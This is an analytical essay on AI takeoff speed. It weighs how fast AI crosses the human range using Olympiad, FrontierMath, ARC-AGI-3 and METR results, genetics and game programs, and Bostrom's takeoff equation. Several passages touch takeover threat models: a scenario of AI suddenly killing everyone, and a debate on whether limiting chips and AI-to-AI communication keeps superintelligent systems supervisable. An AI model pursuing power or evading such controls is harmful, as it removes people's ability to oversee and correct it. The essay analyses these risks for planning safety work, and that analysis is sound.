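The two AI systems scored 35 points at the Olympiad, which put them at the 92nd percentile. But the other contestants were already the best young mathematicians in their countries. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* includes Nat McAleese's estimate that about 20 of the 17 million American teenagers in high school could win gold, or roughly one in a million. By that estimate, AI was close to the top of the range for people of that age, although some contestants solved problem 6 and neither system did.

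The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing AI with the contestants too directly. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions, lets all six work together, and submits only their best answers. Students who might have missed a bronze medal could then reliably win gold. If the leader also withdrew the team whenever it had no good answers, nobody would hear about the failures.

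OpenAI said it had kept to the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google gave its system some general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, but the Olympiad's own graders marked its answers. Tao's warning matters a lot for judging which company has the better system, but less for placing AI in the human range, because nearly all teenagers would still score zero with most of the help he described.

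### Rapid gains that are hard to place

The score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems in a collection by the research group Epoch AI, went from nearly zero to nearly perfect in fourteen months. The test also changed in that time. The 2025 score was on the original 50 problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned the 2026 score on a revised set of 43, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections explain little of the gain. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, a 2025 score of 5% on the whole set would have been less than 9% on the rest.

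The human range on this test is harder to locate. Mathematicians wrote the problems in their own specialities, and most people would get none of them right. A typical professional mathematician might not do much better outside their own field. A model that scored 5% in 2025 may therefore already have been ahead of nearly everyone, in which case most of the later gain happened above the range of individual people.

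ARC-AGI-3 is nearly the opposite, because people find it manageable. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of reasoning, built it from small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, so a model with a low score clearly lacks some ability that people have. But we can't tell from this comparison whether a model that scores 62.7% is level with a weak player or below all of them.

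The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a second score, 99.9%, for the same model on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what information the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score, from its standard harness, to compare the model with others. Both scores are legitimate, but whether AI has left the human range on these games depends on how much of the surrounding software is counted as part of the AI.

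METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on each task, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released 29 months later. That is about six doublings, or one every five months. For models since 2024 alone, METR found a doubling time of 89 days. It later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks are too easy for such models.

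These are probably the best figures on the pace of progress, but they don't show how a model compares with a weak programmer. Someone with little talent for programming might never finish a task that takes an expert twenty minutes, while an expert given four hours could presumably finish most four-hour tasks. Neither person has a position on METR's scale. A model whose horizon went from one hour to eight has clearly improved, but it might have gone from poor to average, or from good to better than anyone.

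### Longer and less tidy work

A model that can do sixteen-hour tasks might also be able to carry out small research projects by itself. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act over many steps. The agents, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

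Two papers is a very small sample, and newer models have come out since. The standard was also high, since most people couldn't do the engineering, let alone satisfy the authors. The study is good evidence that those agents were less capable than a successful AI researcher, but poor evidence that they were less capable than an ordinary person.

OpenAI's own record is similarly mixed. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) noted that a person had needed to step in on over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Many of these successes were therefore the joint work of a person and a model, though an employer would probably be happy with an intern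 who needed help that often.

This fits with METR's long horizons because METR's tasks mostly have a clear goal and a way to check the answer. In research, someone has to notice when an experiment is answering the wrong question, and a program can't easily check for that.

The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) argues that AI has advanced most where data is plentiful, feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. It expects slower progress on problems such as curing cancer, where results take years and are hard to interpret. This explains the order of events fairly well. OpenAI has announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and says it took 88 hours. Three years earlier, it had described its models as good at grade-school maths.

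*Infinite midwit*, an essay on what models still lack, makes the stronger claim that AI has only objective intelligence, the kind used for problems with answers that others can verify. It says AI lacks subjective intelligence, the kind used for questions such as how to live a good life, and that this gap is as large as it was in 2022. The evidence is mostly the quality of AI writing, which the essay describes as grammatically faultless and lifeless. Many readers would agree, but the claim is hard to test, since any fair test that a model passed would seem to count as a test of objective intelligence.

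Uneven abilities also change how progress looks. One forum commenter suggested that an AI's results at a job depend on the parts it does best while it is far below people, and on the parts it does worst once it is near their level. Improving at what it already does well then makes little difference, as with the self-driving car's reflexes. Since an AI's weaknesses may be unlike a person's, the commenter thought human evolution might be a poor guide to how fast AI can go from a chimpanzee's level to Einstein's. An AI built more like a brain might do it faster.

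### If people differ widely

The simplest explanation for why language models have moved slowly through the human range is that the range is wide. In February 2025, Rafael Harth argued in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* that the distance from "village idiot" to "Einstein" is large, and that people who expected otherwise had reasoned badly from the similarity of human brains. A participant in the later discussion of Yudkowsky's reply agreed, saying that the inference had never been sound and that language models had only made people notice.

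Language models are better evidence than chess programs of how fast AI moves through the human range, because one model can take a law exam, write software and prove theorems. GPT-4 was already a fair match for law candidates in 2023, but agents in 2026 still couldn't satisfy the researchers behind a conference paper. If general ability had been all that was missing, models might have gone from weak to brilliant at all of these tasks within months.

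Yudkowsky's defenders can point out that language models, like human brains, can differ greatly in ability despite having similar designs. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025, have broadly similar designs and training, yet GPT-5 is far more capable. A participant in the discussion compared them to the "village idiot" and Einstein, and thought the 2008 essay had anticipated this gap by treating differences among people as small adjustments to an engine. The comparison supports the claim that the human range is narrow in design, but not the claim that AI would cross it quickly, since knowing roughly how GPT-5 works didn't let every other company match it at once.

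This explanation would look doubtful if a general system went from weak human performance to better than the best human on many unfamiliar tasks within weeks, without a large increase in spending. The closest case so far is ARC-AGI-3, where the best score rose by more than 60 points in about six months. But ARC-AGI-3 covers only one kind of task, and companies were spending enormous sums at the time.

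### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Another possibility is that the human range is narrow, but models are still rather poor at reasoning and make up for it with vast knowledge, including knowledge of how people usually solve problems. A participant in the 2025 discussion proposed that performance rises less steeply with knowledge than with intelligence. If so, models that improve mostly by gaining knowledge will move slowly through the human range, even if a small improvement in reasoning would carry them across it.

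The main evidence is that models need far more examples than people do. Suppose a person learns to play a new card game well in 100 hands, and a program needs 100,000. If the program plays all 100,000, the two end up equally good, and a test of how well they play won't show which learns faster. People also improve much more from their first thousand games of chess or Go than a program does.

Critics answered that developers haven't tried very hard to make game programs learn from few games, because a program can so easily play against itself. The networks in these programs are also much smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally learn more from each example. One critic doubted that anyone can separate intelligence from knowledge, since much of what we call intelligence may be knowing how to solve problems. People who get better at one skill rarely improve much at unrelated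 ones, and toddlers outdo chimpanzees mainly at learning from others.

The knowledge explanation doesn't account well for models succeeding at something nobody has done before. According to *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The model couldn't have remembered a disproof that didn't exist, although it could have combined known methods that no single mathematician had mastered. The ARC-AGI-3 scores also count against the explanation, because the games are meant to be new to the player. Practice on similar games may have helped, though.

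A direct test would be to teach people and models the same new skill and count the examples each needed, as the odd-one-out experiment did with children and monkeys. If models needed no more examples than people but still took years to get from average to excellent, a lack of reasoning ability wouldn't explain the delay.

### Learning from human writing

A language model goes from random settings to something like human ability in a single training run of a few months. AlphaGo Zero also reached human level in one run but kept improving past it, whereas further improvement in language models has taken years of work by human researchers. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think this pattern comes from the training material. In their view, a model quickly becomes about as good as the people whose writing it learns to predict, but going further is difficult because the internet has far less brilliant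 writing to imitate than ordinary writing.

On this account, language models' slow crossing of the human range shows little about human intelligence. Yudkowsky seems to hold a similar view. A defender could then keep the original diagram for AI that learns in some other way, since such an AI might still go from random settings to superhuman ability in one training run.

A critic in the 2025 discussion pointed out that progress hadn't slowed as models approached the level of the writing they learned from, though it should have if imitation were the whole explanation. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, and scores on the main tests kept rising steadily as companies added computing power.

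Defenders can reply that developers no longer rely only on imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. This is easiest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so the slowdown might appear only in work that is hard to check, which fits well with the rejected conference papers.

The 2025 Olympiad result fits the imitation account less well. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had developed methods for tasks that are hard to check, like Olympiad proofs, which can run to several pages and take an expert hours to grade. Experts still eventually agree on whether a proof is correct, though. The imitation account would look much weaker if models improved as fast at writing novels or choosing research questions, where experts often disagree.

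### Whether the crossing has begun

Some defenders of the narrow-range claim say that nobody has tested it yet, because language models lack something that all people have. In their view, the time between a weak and a brilliant *general* AI is still unknown. When the 2023 forum user placed GPT-4 above the "village idiot", others objected that it was far below any person at most of what people use their brains for, such as making long-term plans while moving a body through the world. The user replied that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees.

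One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that a more useful standard is whether AI can do a job unaided as well as the worst professionals. They thought it couldn't in many professions, even though it was better than people at most of the individual tasks. They thought it might already meet this standard in therapy and tutoring.

Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, others deny that there is a single line for AI to move along. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that school grades are stages in how children happen to develop, and that the steps between them needn't be distances along a single line. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objects to extrapolating from animals to dull humans, then to smart humans and on to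 AI.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. If later models keep improving in that sense, they will eventually pass people, and he says his argument requires only this. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI can't surpass people, but it isn't enough to measure a crossing, because we can't tell from ordinary usage when a model with such uneven abilities enters or leaves the human range.

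In 2026 some people think AI has crossed the human range and others think it hasn't properly entered it, though both are looking at much the same models. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* argues that machines are now smarter than people and that the world has changed surprisingly little. It quotes Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour and then to your ten smartest friends.

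Anyone who says the crossing hasn't begun needs to say in advance what would count as its beginning. It might begin when an AI holds an ordinary office job for a year with no more help than a weak employee gets. If AI then took another five years to match the best people in that job, the defence would have failed. Without such a standard, a defender can always explain a slow crossing by saying that the AI wasn't general enough.

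### Whether five or ten years is short

Yudkowsky's 7% implies that the crossing was short, even if the figure is an underestimate. One participant in the 2025 discussion went further, saying they would consider the curve close to vertical even if AI needed ten more years, two major theoretical breakthroughs and a recovery from another slump in research. Another thought it was too early to judge. In their view, the best language models could barely reason until December 2024 and were winning Olympiad gold eight months later.

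How long AI has been in the human range depends heavily on which model we count from. By October 2026, it had been there for over six years counting from GPT-3 (roughly 8% of AI's history), about three and a half counting from GPT-4 (roughly 5%), and about two counting from o1 (roughly 3%). AI had not finished crossing the range by then, unless we accept that models had already matched the best people at most intellectual work.

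All of these periods are much shorter than 75 years but much longer than many people expected. In 2008, Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours. Alexander once described a sudden takeoff as an AI going from being as smart as a cow on 1 January to having proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great unsolved problems in mathematics, by 1 February. A participant who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute recalled understanding him to mean days, weeks or months, and said that many of the predictions people made there depended on that timescale.

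For planning AI safety work, comparing the crossing time with weeks is more useful than comparing it with 75 years. Five years is enough time to study several generations of models and correct some mistakes, and is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. If AI still hasn't matched the best people at most intellectual work by 2035, the crossing will have lasted fifteen years since GPT-3, more than a sixth of AI's history, which would be hard to call short by either comparison.

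## How much room there is above the best humans

Yudkowsky's concession about crossing time did not address how much room there is above the best humans. The takeoff argument's third premise is about that room, which could be vast even if the human range is wide.

### Limits on brains that machines don't share

A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, an adult's brain has to run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. An ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times as fast. This ratio exaggerates the difference in thinking speed, because a processor does little in one cycle and billions of neurons work at once.

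Signals also travel slowly through a brain, which limits its size. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* calculates that if a signal must be able to cross the brain and return within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most 60 cm across, because nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres per second. An electronic system the size of a dwarf planet could meet the same requirement. Slow signals probably aren't what keeps human brains small, though, since a 60 cm sphere has about 80 times the volume of a human brain. The difficulty of childbirth and the need for food are more likely reasons, and neither would limit the size of an engineered system.

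Software has other advantages. Physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and share their experiences, according to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Human brains also evolved for work other than science. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky writes that humans are adapted to hunt deer and then argue for a larger share of the meat. He compares Einstein's physics to the fastest car ever made out of jello. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake sixteen hours a day could have 5,760 a month. That figure leaves no time for reading, checking or experiments, so it's only an illustration. The evolutionary point is more convincing, because modern science is a few centuries old and natural selection has had almost no time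 to adapt brains to it.

A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?*, a post that questions whether AI will become incomprehensibly intelligent, argues that humans are probably near the minimum intelligence needed to take over the world, because if less had been enough, our ancestors would have done it earlier. This is plausible, but the delay may also reflect how long culture took to accumulate.

### Speed, numbers and quality

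Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, summarizes:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves as it gains members or organizes them better.
- A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster.

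*From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes his example of a simulated human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed, which could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Scientific American describes a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about it. Einstein took about eight years, or 70,000 hours, so he would have had to think roughly 70,000 times faster.

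Having many minds helps most when a problem can be split into parts. Ten thousand Einsteins could try ten thousand approaches to a proof at once, but they would gain much less on a calculation where each step depends on the previous one.

A speed or collective superintelligence could be enormously powerful even if none of its minds were better than Einstein's. Only quality superintelligence requires the line in Yudkowsky's diagram to continue far to the right of Einstein. Bostrom supports the idea of quality superintelligence by pointing out that isolated hunter-gatherer bands, without the help of a large civilization, have skills that exceed those of any other animal. This is some evidence that better brains can make a qualitative difference, though even an isolated band inherits language and techniques from earlier generations.

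### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

One attempt to put a number on the room above the best humans comes from Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*. He argued that people already carry, scattered among them, the DNA variants for someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person. His calculation assumes that the effects of variants simply add up:

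y = Σ gᵢxᵢ + ε

Here y is a person's intelligence, gᵢ records which version of variant *i* the person has, xᵢ is the effect of that variant, and ε covers everything else, including upbringing. Hsu estimated that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence.

In the simplest model, each genetic variant is a coin toss, and heads is the favourable version. In 10,000 tosses, the average number of heads is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. A person with all 10,000 favourable versions would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. Nobody like this has ever lived because the chance of tossing 10,000 heads in a row is practically zero.

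However, Hsu's data suggest that most of the harmful versions are rare. In another of his examples, each has a frequency of 10%, so an average person has 1,000 of them. One SD is then about √1,000, or 32 variants, and removing all 1,000 would add about 32 SDs rather than 100. If genes accounted for only half the variation in intelligence, the gain would fall to about 23 SDs. The figure of 10,000 variants is also uncertain, because the signal Hsu used to estimate it was weaker than the noise in his data.

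Breeders have greatly changed other traits. In an experiment lasting more than 100 generations, maize lines selected for high and low oil content ended up 32 of the original standard deviations apart. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. But a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't expect another thirtyfold increase.

### What a hundred SDs would mean

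An SD measures how much people differ, so 100 SDs may be a large or small change in the trait itself. For height, 100 SDs is about seven metres, far less than Alexander's comparison on Slate Star Codex suggests. He wrote that Hsu's estimate sounded as absurd as a food supplement that made someone five light years tall. Adding seven metres would make a man nearly nine metres tall, but he would be unable to stand. At five times normal height he would weigh about 125 times as much, on bones with only 25 times the cross-section. The additive model would correctly predict his height, but not that his body wouldn't work.

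We have no unit for intelligence equivalent to the metre. Alexander translated 100 SDs as an IQ of about 1,000, but at 15 points per SD it would be 1,600. Neither number has an agreed meaning, because IQ only ranks people, and the top person among eight billion would be a little over six SDs above average.

Geneticists accept part of Hsu's reasoning. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated that editing embryos could in theory produce people many SDs from today's average. Changing five places in the genome might lower one kind of cholesterol by about five SDs. They also note that most genetic variation is additive. But many variants affect several traits, and some combinations might interact badly or leave an embryo unable to survive. If natural selection strongly favours people near the average for a trait, a large change in that trait could also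 do serious harm. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, stresses the considerable risk and uncertain benefits.

The biologist PZ Myers is more dismissive in Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). He compares Hsu to a novice who designs a car by choosing every part, including the seats and steering, purely for speed. Myers also objects that 10,000 genes would be half the human genome, but Hsu was counting variants, and one gene can contain many. MIT Technology Review's *We won’t use CRISPR to make super-smart babies* quotes three medical scientists who think the "implausibility" of influencing intelligence may be the best protection against misuse of gene editing.

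These objections are strong reasons to doubt that a healthy person 100 SDs above average could be produced, but weaker reasons to doubt that better minds are possible, since a computer doesn't need a liver or an immune system. Nobody knows whether the additive model holds for even ten SDs, but if it did, the result would be well beyond anyone who has ever lived.

### How far game programs have gone

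In games, we can measure some of the room above the best humans. The program Stockfish has an estimated rating of about 3,650 at ordinary chess. Against it, Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882 would score about 1.2 points in 100 games, or two or three draws. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,103 on a different list, for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. Ratings depend on the pool of opponents, and programs mostly play one another, so these gaps are approximate.

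A 2014 match gives a more direct comparison. Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, started two games against Stockfish a pawn ahead and played two more with help from an older chess program. Stockfish won each pair of games 1.5–0.5.

Programs are therefore roughly 800 to 1,200 points above the best human at chess. A beginner is about 2,000 points below the champion, so by this measure the human range is wider than the gap between the champion and current programs. Yudkowsky's diagram shows the opposite. But chess ratings may understate the gain at the top. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and if so, a perfect player couldn't reliably beat a nearly perfect one.

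The gap seems larger in Go. Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss to AlphaGo Lee implies a rating of about 3,500 for him, nearly 1,700 points below AlphaGo Zero's, though five games are a poor basis for a rating. A high rating also doesn't rule out strange weaknesses. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered.

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, who played the program Chinook in 1994, had lost only a handful of games in four decades, so even a superintelligence could have done little better against him than draw.

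### Any computation, given enough paper

Some sceptics deny that any mind could differ from ours in kind. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine, following written rules, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time can follow the same rules. On this view, humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees didn't, and minds past that threshold can differ only in speed and memory.

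The mathematics is correct, but a person would be far too slow. Training a large language model takes something like 10²⁵ operations, which at one operation a second would take a person more than twenty million times the age of the universe. Someone who worked through Stockfish's program by hand could also beat Carlsen without understanding why any of the moves were good. The skill would be in the program, and being able to follow a program doesn't help anyone to invent it.

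Writing things down doesn't fully make up for a small working memory either. A mathematician can write down a thousand facts but can think about only a few of them at once, and may never notice a connection that involves fifty. One reply to *How Smart Are Humans?* describes a difference in quantity as "a difference in kind."

Still, the sceptics are right that people can often check, step by step, a proof they could never have found. This matters for safety because it means a superintelligence's work needn't be wholly beyond human understanding, provided it doesn't have too many steps.

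### Systems that no mind can predict

Chaos limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only ten doublings, or twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only twenty more. The limit for the real atmosphere is stricter, because errors in its smallest eddies grow fastest. Meteorologists usually put it at around two weeks, so no mind could forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year.

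The difficulty of long-range prediction is a good reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligence plans every event years in advance, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could achieve its goals, because control often doesn't require long predictions. A pilot can't predict turbulence five minutes ahead but keeps the plane level by correcting quickly. An AI that could revise its plans every second might likewise succeed in a world it couldn't forecast.

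### Waiting for experiments and other people

Thought is only one part of most projects. Suppose that developing a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of trials. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the total from ten years to six, making the project only about 1.7 times as fast. Other projects need permits, factories or the cooperation of reluctant people.

But better thinking can reduce the waiting, because a scientist who understands a problem well needs fewer experiments. Yudkowsky considered even Einstein very inefficient at learning from evidence. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* gives an example from AI research. In 2000, a paper in *Nature* explained the benefits of a simple component for neural networks, but researchers ignored the component for about a decade, and it became standard only around 2015. They could have seen its value from the published work, without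 new data.

The post's author replied that any mind with a lot of information has to skim most of it, so even an ideal AI would miss things that look obvious in hindsight. That is probably true, but an AI that had read every paper in the field could still miss far fewer. The objection is strongest for work like drug trials, where the delay comes from the human body, and much weaker for mathematics.

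### Whether the brain is already near its best

*How Smart Are Humans?* raises the possibility that the brain's methods are already close to the most efficient possible. For some problems, the running time of every known method can double with each item added. A computer a million times faster could handle only about twenty more items, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If much of intelligence consists of solving such problems, faster hardware and cleverer programs would bring modest gains.

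The number of chess positions also grows exponentially with each move searched, yet programs passed the champions by learning which moves to ignore. According to a commenter on Slate Star Codex, a phone can now run a program that beats Carlsen while using less power than his brain. Brains are therefore far from the limit of efficiency for chess. They may be much closer to it for seeing or walking, which evolution has been improving for hundreds of millions of years.

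Even if no machine could do more with 20 watts than a human brain does, a 100-megawatt data centre could match five million brains. The post accepts that AI would gain from extra speed, memory and data, and that unchecked AI systems would probably end up with most of the power on Earth. But it argues that this kind of growth is easier to control, because people can limit the supply of chips and keep AI systems from communicating freely. A commenter doubted this, arguing that a group of AIs that together outthink humanity would be about as hard to supervise as one brilliant AI.

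### Low ceilings and high ones

The room above the best humans varies greatly from task to task:

| Task | Room above the best humans | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Almost none | The best humans could already draw against nearly perfect play |
| Predicting the weather a year ahead | Almost none | Small errors grow exponentially |
| Labelling photographs | Little | People make few mistakes, and some pictures have no clear answer |
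| Go | Large | Programs are already far ahead |
| Mathematics and software | Probably very large | Problems can be arbitrarily hard, and a computer can check many of the answers |
| Developing drugs | Large for choosing a drug, small for testing it | Trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond |

It is harder to judge how far AI could surpass the best humans in politics and business. Nobody can predict either one far ahead, but a small advantage in persuasion or planning can win an election or a market. AI research combines tasks with a lot of room for improvement and tasks with little. A superintelligence might think of far better experiments than any human researcher, but it would still have to wait for computers to run them.

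## From the width of the human range to the speed of takeoff

The takeoff argument's conclusion about speed relies on premise 4, that the effort or time it takes to improve AI corresponds to distance on the scale of intelligence, because the amount of room above the best humans doesn't determine how soon AI will move into it.

*Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, an explanation for newcomers, applies the premise to an invented scale on which rats score 30, chimps 60, the "village idiot" 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. If AI matches rats in 2020 and chimps in 2035, it would match the "village idiot" in 2050 and Einstein in 2055. AI crosses the human range in five years because the range is ten points wide and AI gains two points a year. At half a point a year, it would need twenty years to cross the same range.

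### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom's equation for the pace of improvement appears in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to his book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, whether it comes from researchers, from spending on computers or from the AI itself. Recalcitrance is resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further gain takes. If both stay constant while AI crosses the human range, then:

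crossing time = width of the range × recalcitrance ÷ optimization power

Width is only one of the three quantities. As an invented example, suppose a narrow range is 20 points wide and a wide one is 120:

| | AI gains 1 point a year | AI gains 20 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range (20 points) | 20 years | 1 day |
| Wide range (120 points) | 120 years | 6 days |

A twenty-year takeoff is slow by Bostrom's definitions, and a six-day takeoff is fast. The width of the human range alone therefore doesn't determine whether a takeoff is fast.

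We can't use the equation to determine which column we are in, because nobody has a unit for intelligence. Recalcitrance is whatever effort a gain turns out to need, so no result could prove the equation wrong. The equation is more useful for showing how feedback works. Once AI does much of the research, optimization power rises with intelligence. If an AI twice as intelligent contributes twice the effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, but if recalcitrance doubles as well, it grows at a constant rate.

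Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because an AI that reads very fast could learn a great deal from the internet. A reader objected that AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The objection was right about language models, so AI can't get a sudden boost at human level from reading it for the first time.

### Measuring takeoff by economic growth

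Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff doesn't need a unit of intelligence. According to AI Impacts, he suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast by ordinary economic standards, because doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate of about 3%.

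Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff was more likely, because someone usually works out how to build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that gradual AI progress can fail to meet the definition of a slow takeoff, because AI may have little effect on the economy until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else stays constant. After four and a half years, world output has grown by only half. It then doubles in a single year, although it hadn't doubled over the previous four years. AI grew at the same rate throughout.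 The example is plausible, since AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue growth of leading AI companies at about 4.1 times a year.

Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, but not explosive economic growth. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, economic statistics would give no warning, however long AI had spent inside the human range.

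### Converting the range into years

To convert the width of the human range into the time AI would take to cross it, we need to know how far AI advances for a given amount of effort. Forecasters often measure this effort in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the computation.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about one SD of human ability. He compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for which the spread of human scores is known:

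| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT (college entrance) | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate school entrance) | 1.0 SDs |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP calculus | 1.9 SDs |

The average lead is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which means each tenfold increase added roughly 0.8 to 1.2 SDs. The gains were similar for OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each did about one SD better than its predecessor on programming contests and a mathematics competition, probably with about ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning.

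A forum essay that treats intelligence as the logarithm of compute puts the gain much higher, at about 50 IQ points (3.3 SDs) for each tenfold increase in compute. The range from three SDs below average to three above is 90 IQ points wide, so AI would cross it with slightly less than two tenfold increases.

| Gain per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases needed | Time at one a year | Time at ten a year |
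|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 SD | 6 | 6 years | About 7 months |
| About 3.3 SDs | About 2 | About 2 years | About 2½ months |

Tenfold growth a year is close to the recent pace. Greenblatt estimates that pace at about 15 times a year. At that rate, crossing the human range would take about five years instead of six.

Language models' slow progress through the human range fits the six-year figure better than the two-year one, but this is only a rough check because people disagree about when the models entered that range.

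The table also leaves out the roughly 11 million people who are more than three SDs above average. Widening the range to include the single highest and lowest scorers would roughly double all the times.

Ten tenfold increases a year would probably require AI to do most of the research. Greenblatt's median guess is six in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company. But AI that can fully automate research already matches the best human researchers, so it would have crossed the human range in AI research before reaching that pace. The seven-month crossing is therefore unlikely for AI research, even if progress becomes much faster afterwards. It is more plausible for skills that AI still lacks when it automates research, because AI could then cross the human range in those skills at the faster pace.

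### Why the estimates differ

The essay gets its figure by comparing two curves. The chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 50 IQ points. AI's score on a typical benchmark rises from below 10% to above 90% with about a tenfold increase in effective compute. The essay therefore treats 50 IQ points as equivalent to a tenfold increase in effective compute.

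The comparison is shaky because the IQ questions and the benchmarks are different tests. A commenter also pointed out that researchers choose which benchmarks to publish and try to make them hard enough to last, so the curves partly reflect those choices. The essay allows for 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase.

It also cites TrackingAI, a project that gives IQ tests to language models. On questions kept offline so that models can't have seen the answers, the top score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or 15–20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, that is 1.0 to 1.3 SDs per tenfold increase, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

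The essay calls this an underestimate because AI's abilities are uneven. Suppose a test has five kinds of question, and a model masters them one at a time, taking a year for each. Its success on any one kind rises quickly, but its total score takes five years to reach the top. The essay's 50 points describe progress on one kind of question, while Greenblatt's one SD describes progress on a whole exam. The whole-exam figure is probably the better guide for general AI, because AI needs to overcome its weaknesses before it can replace a person.

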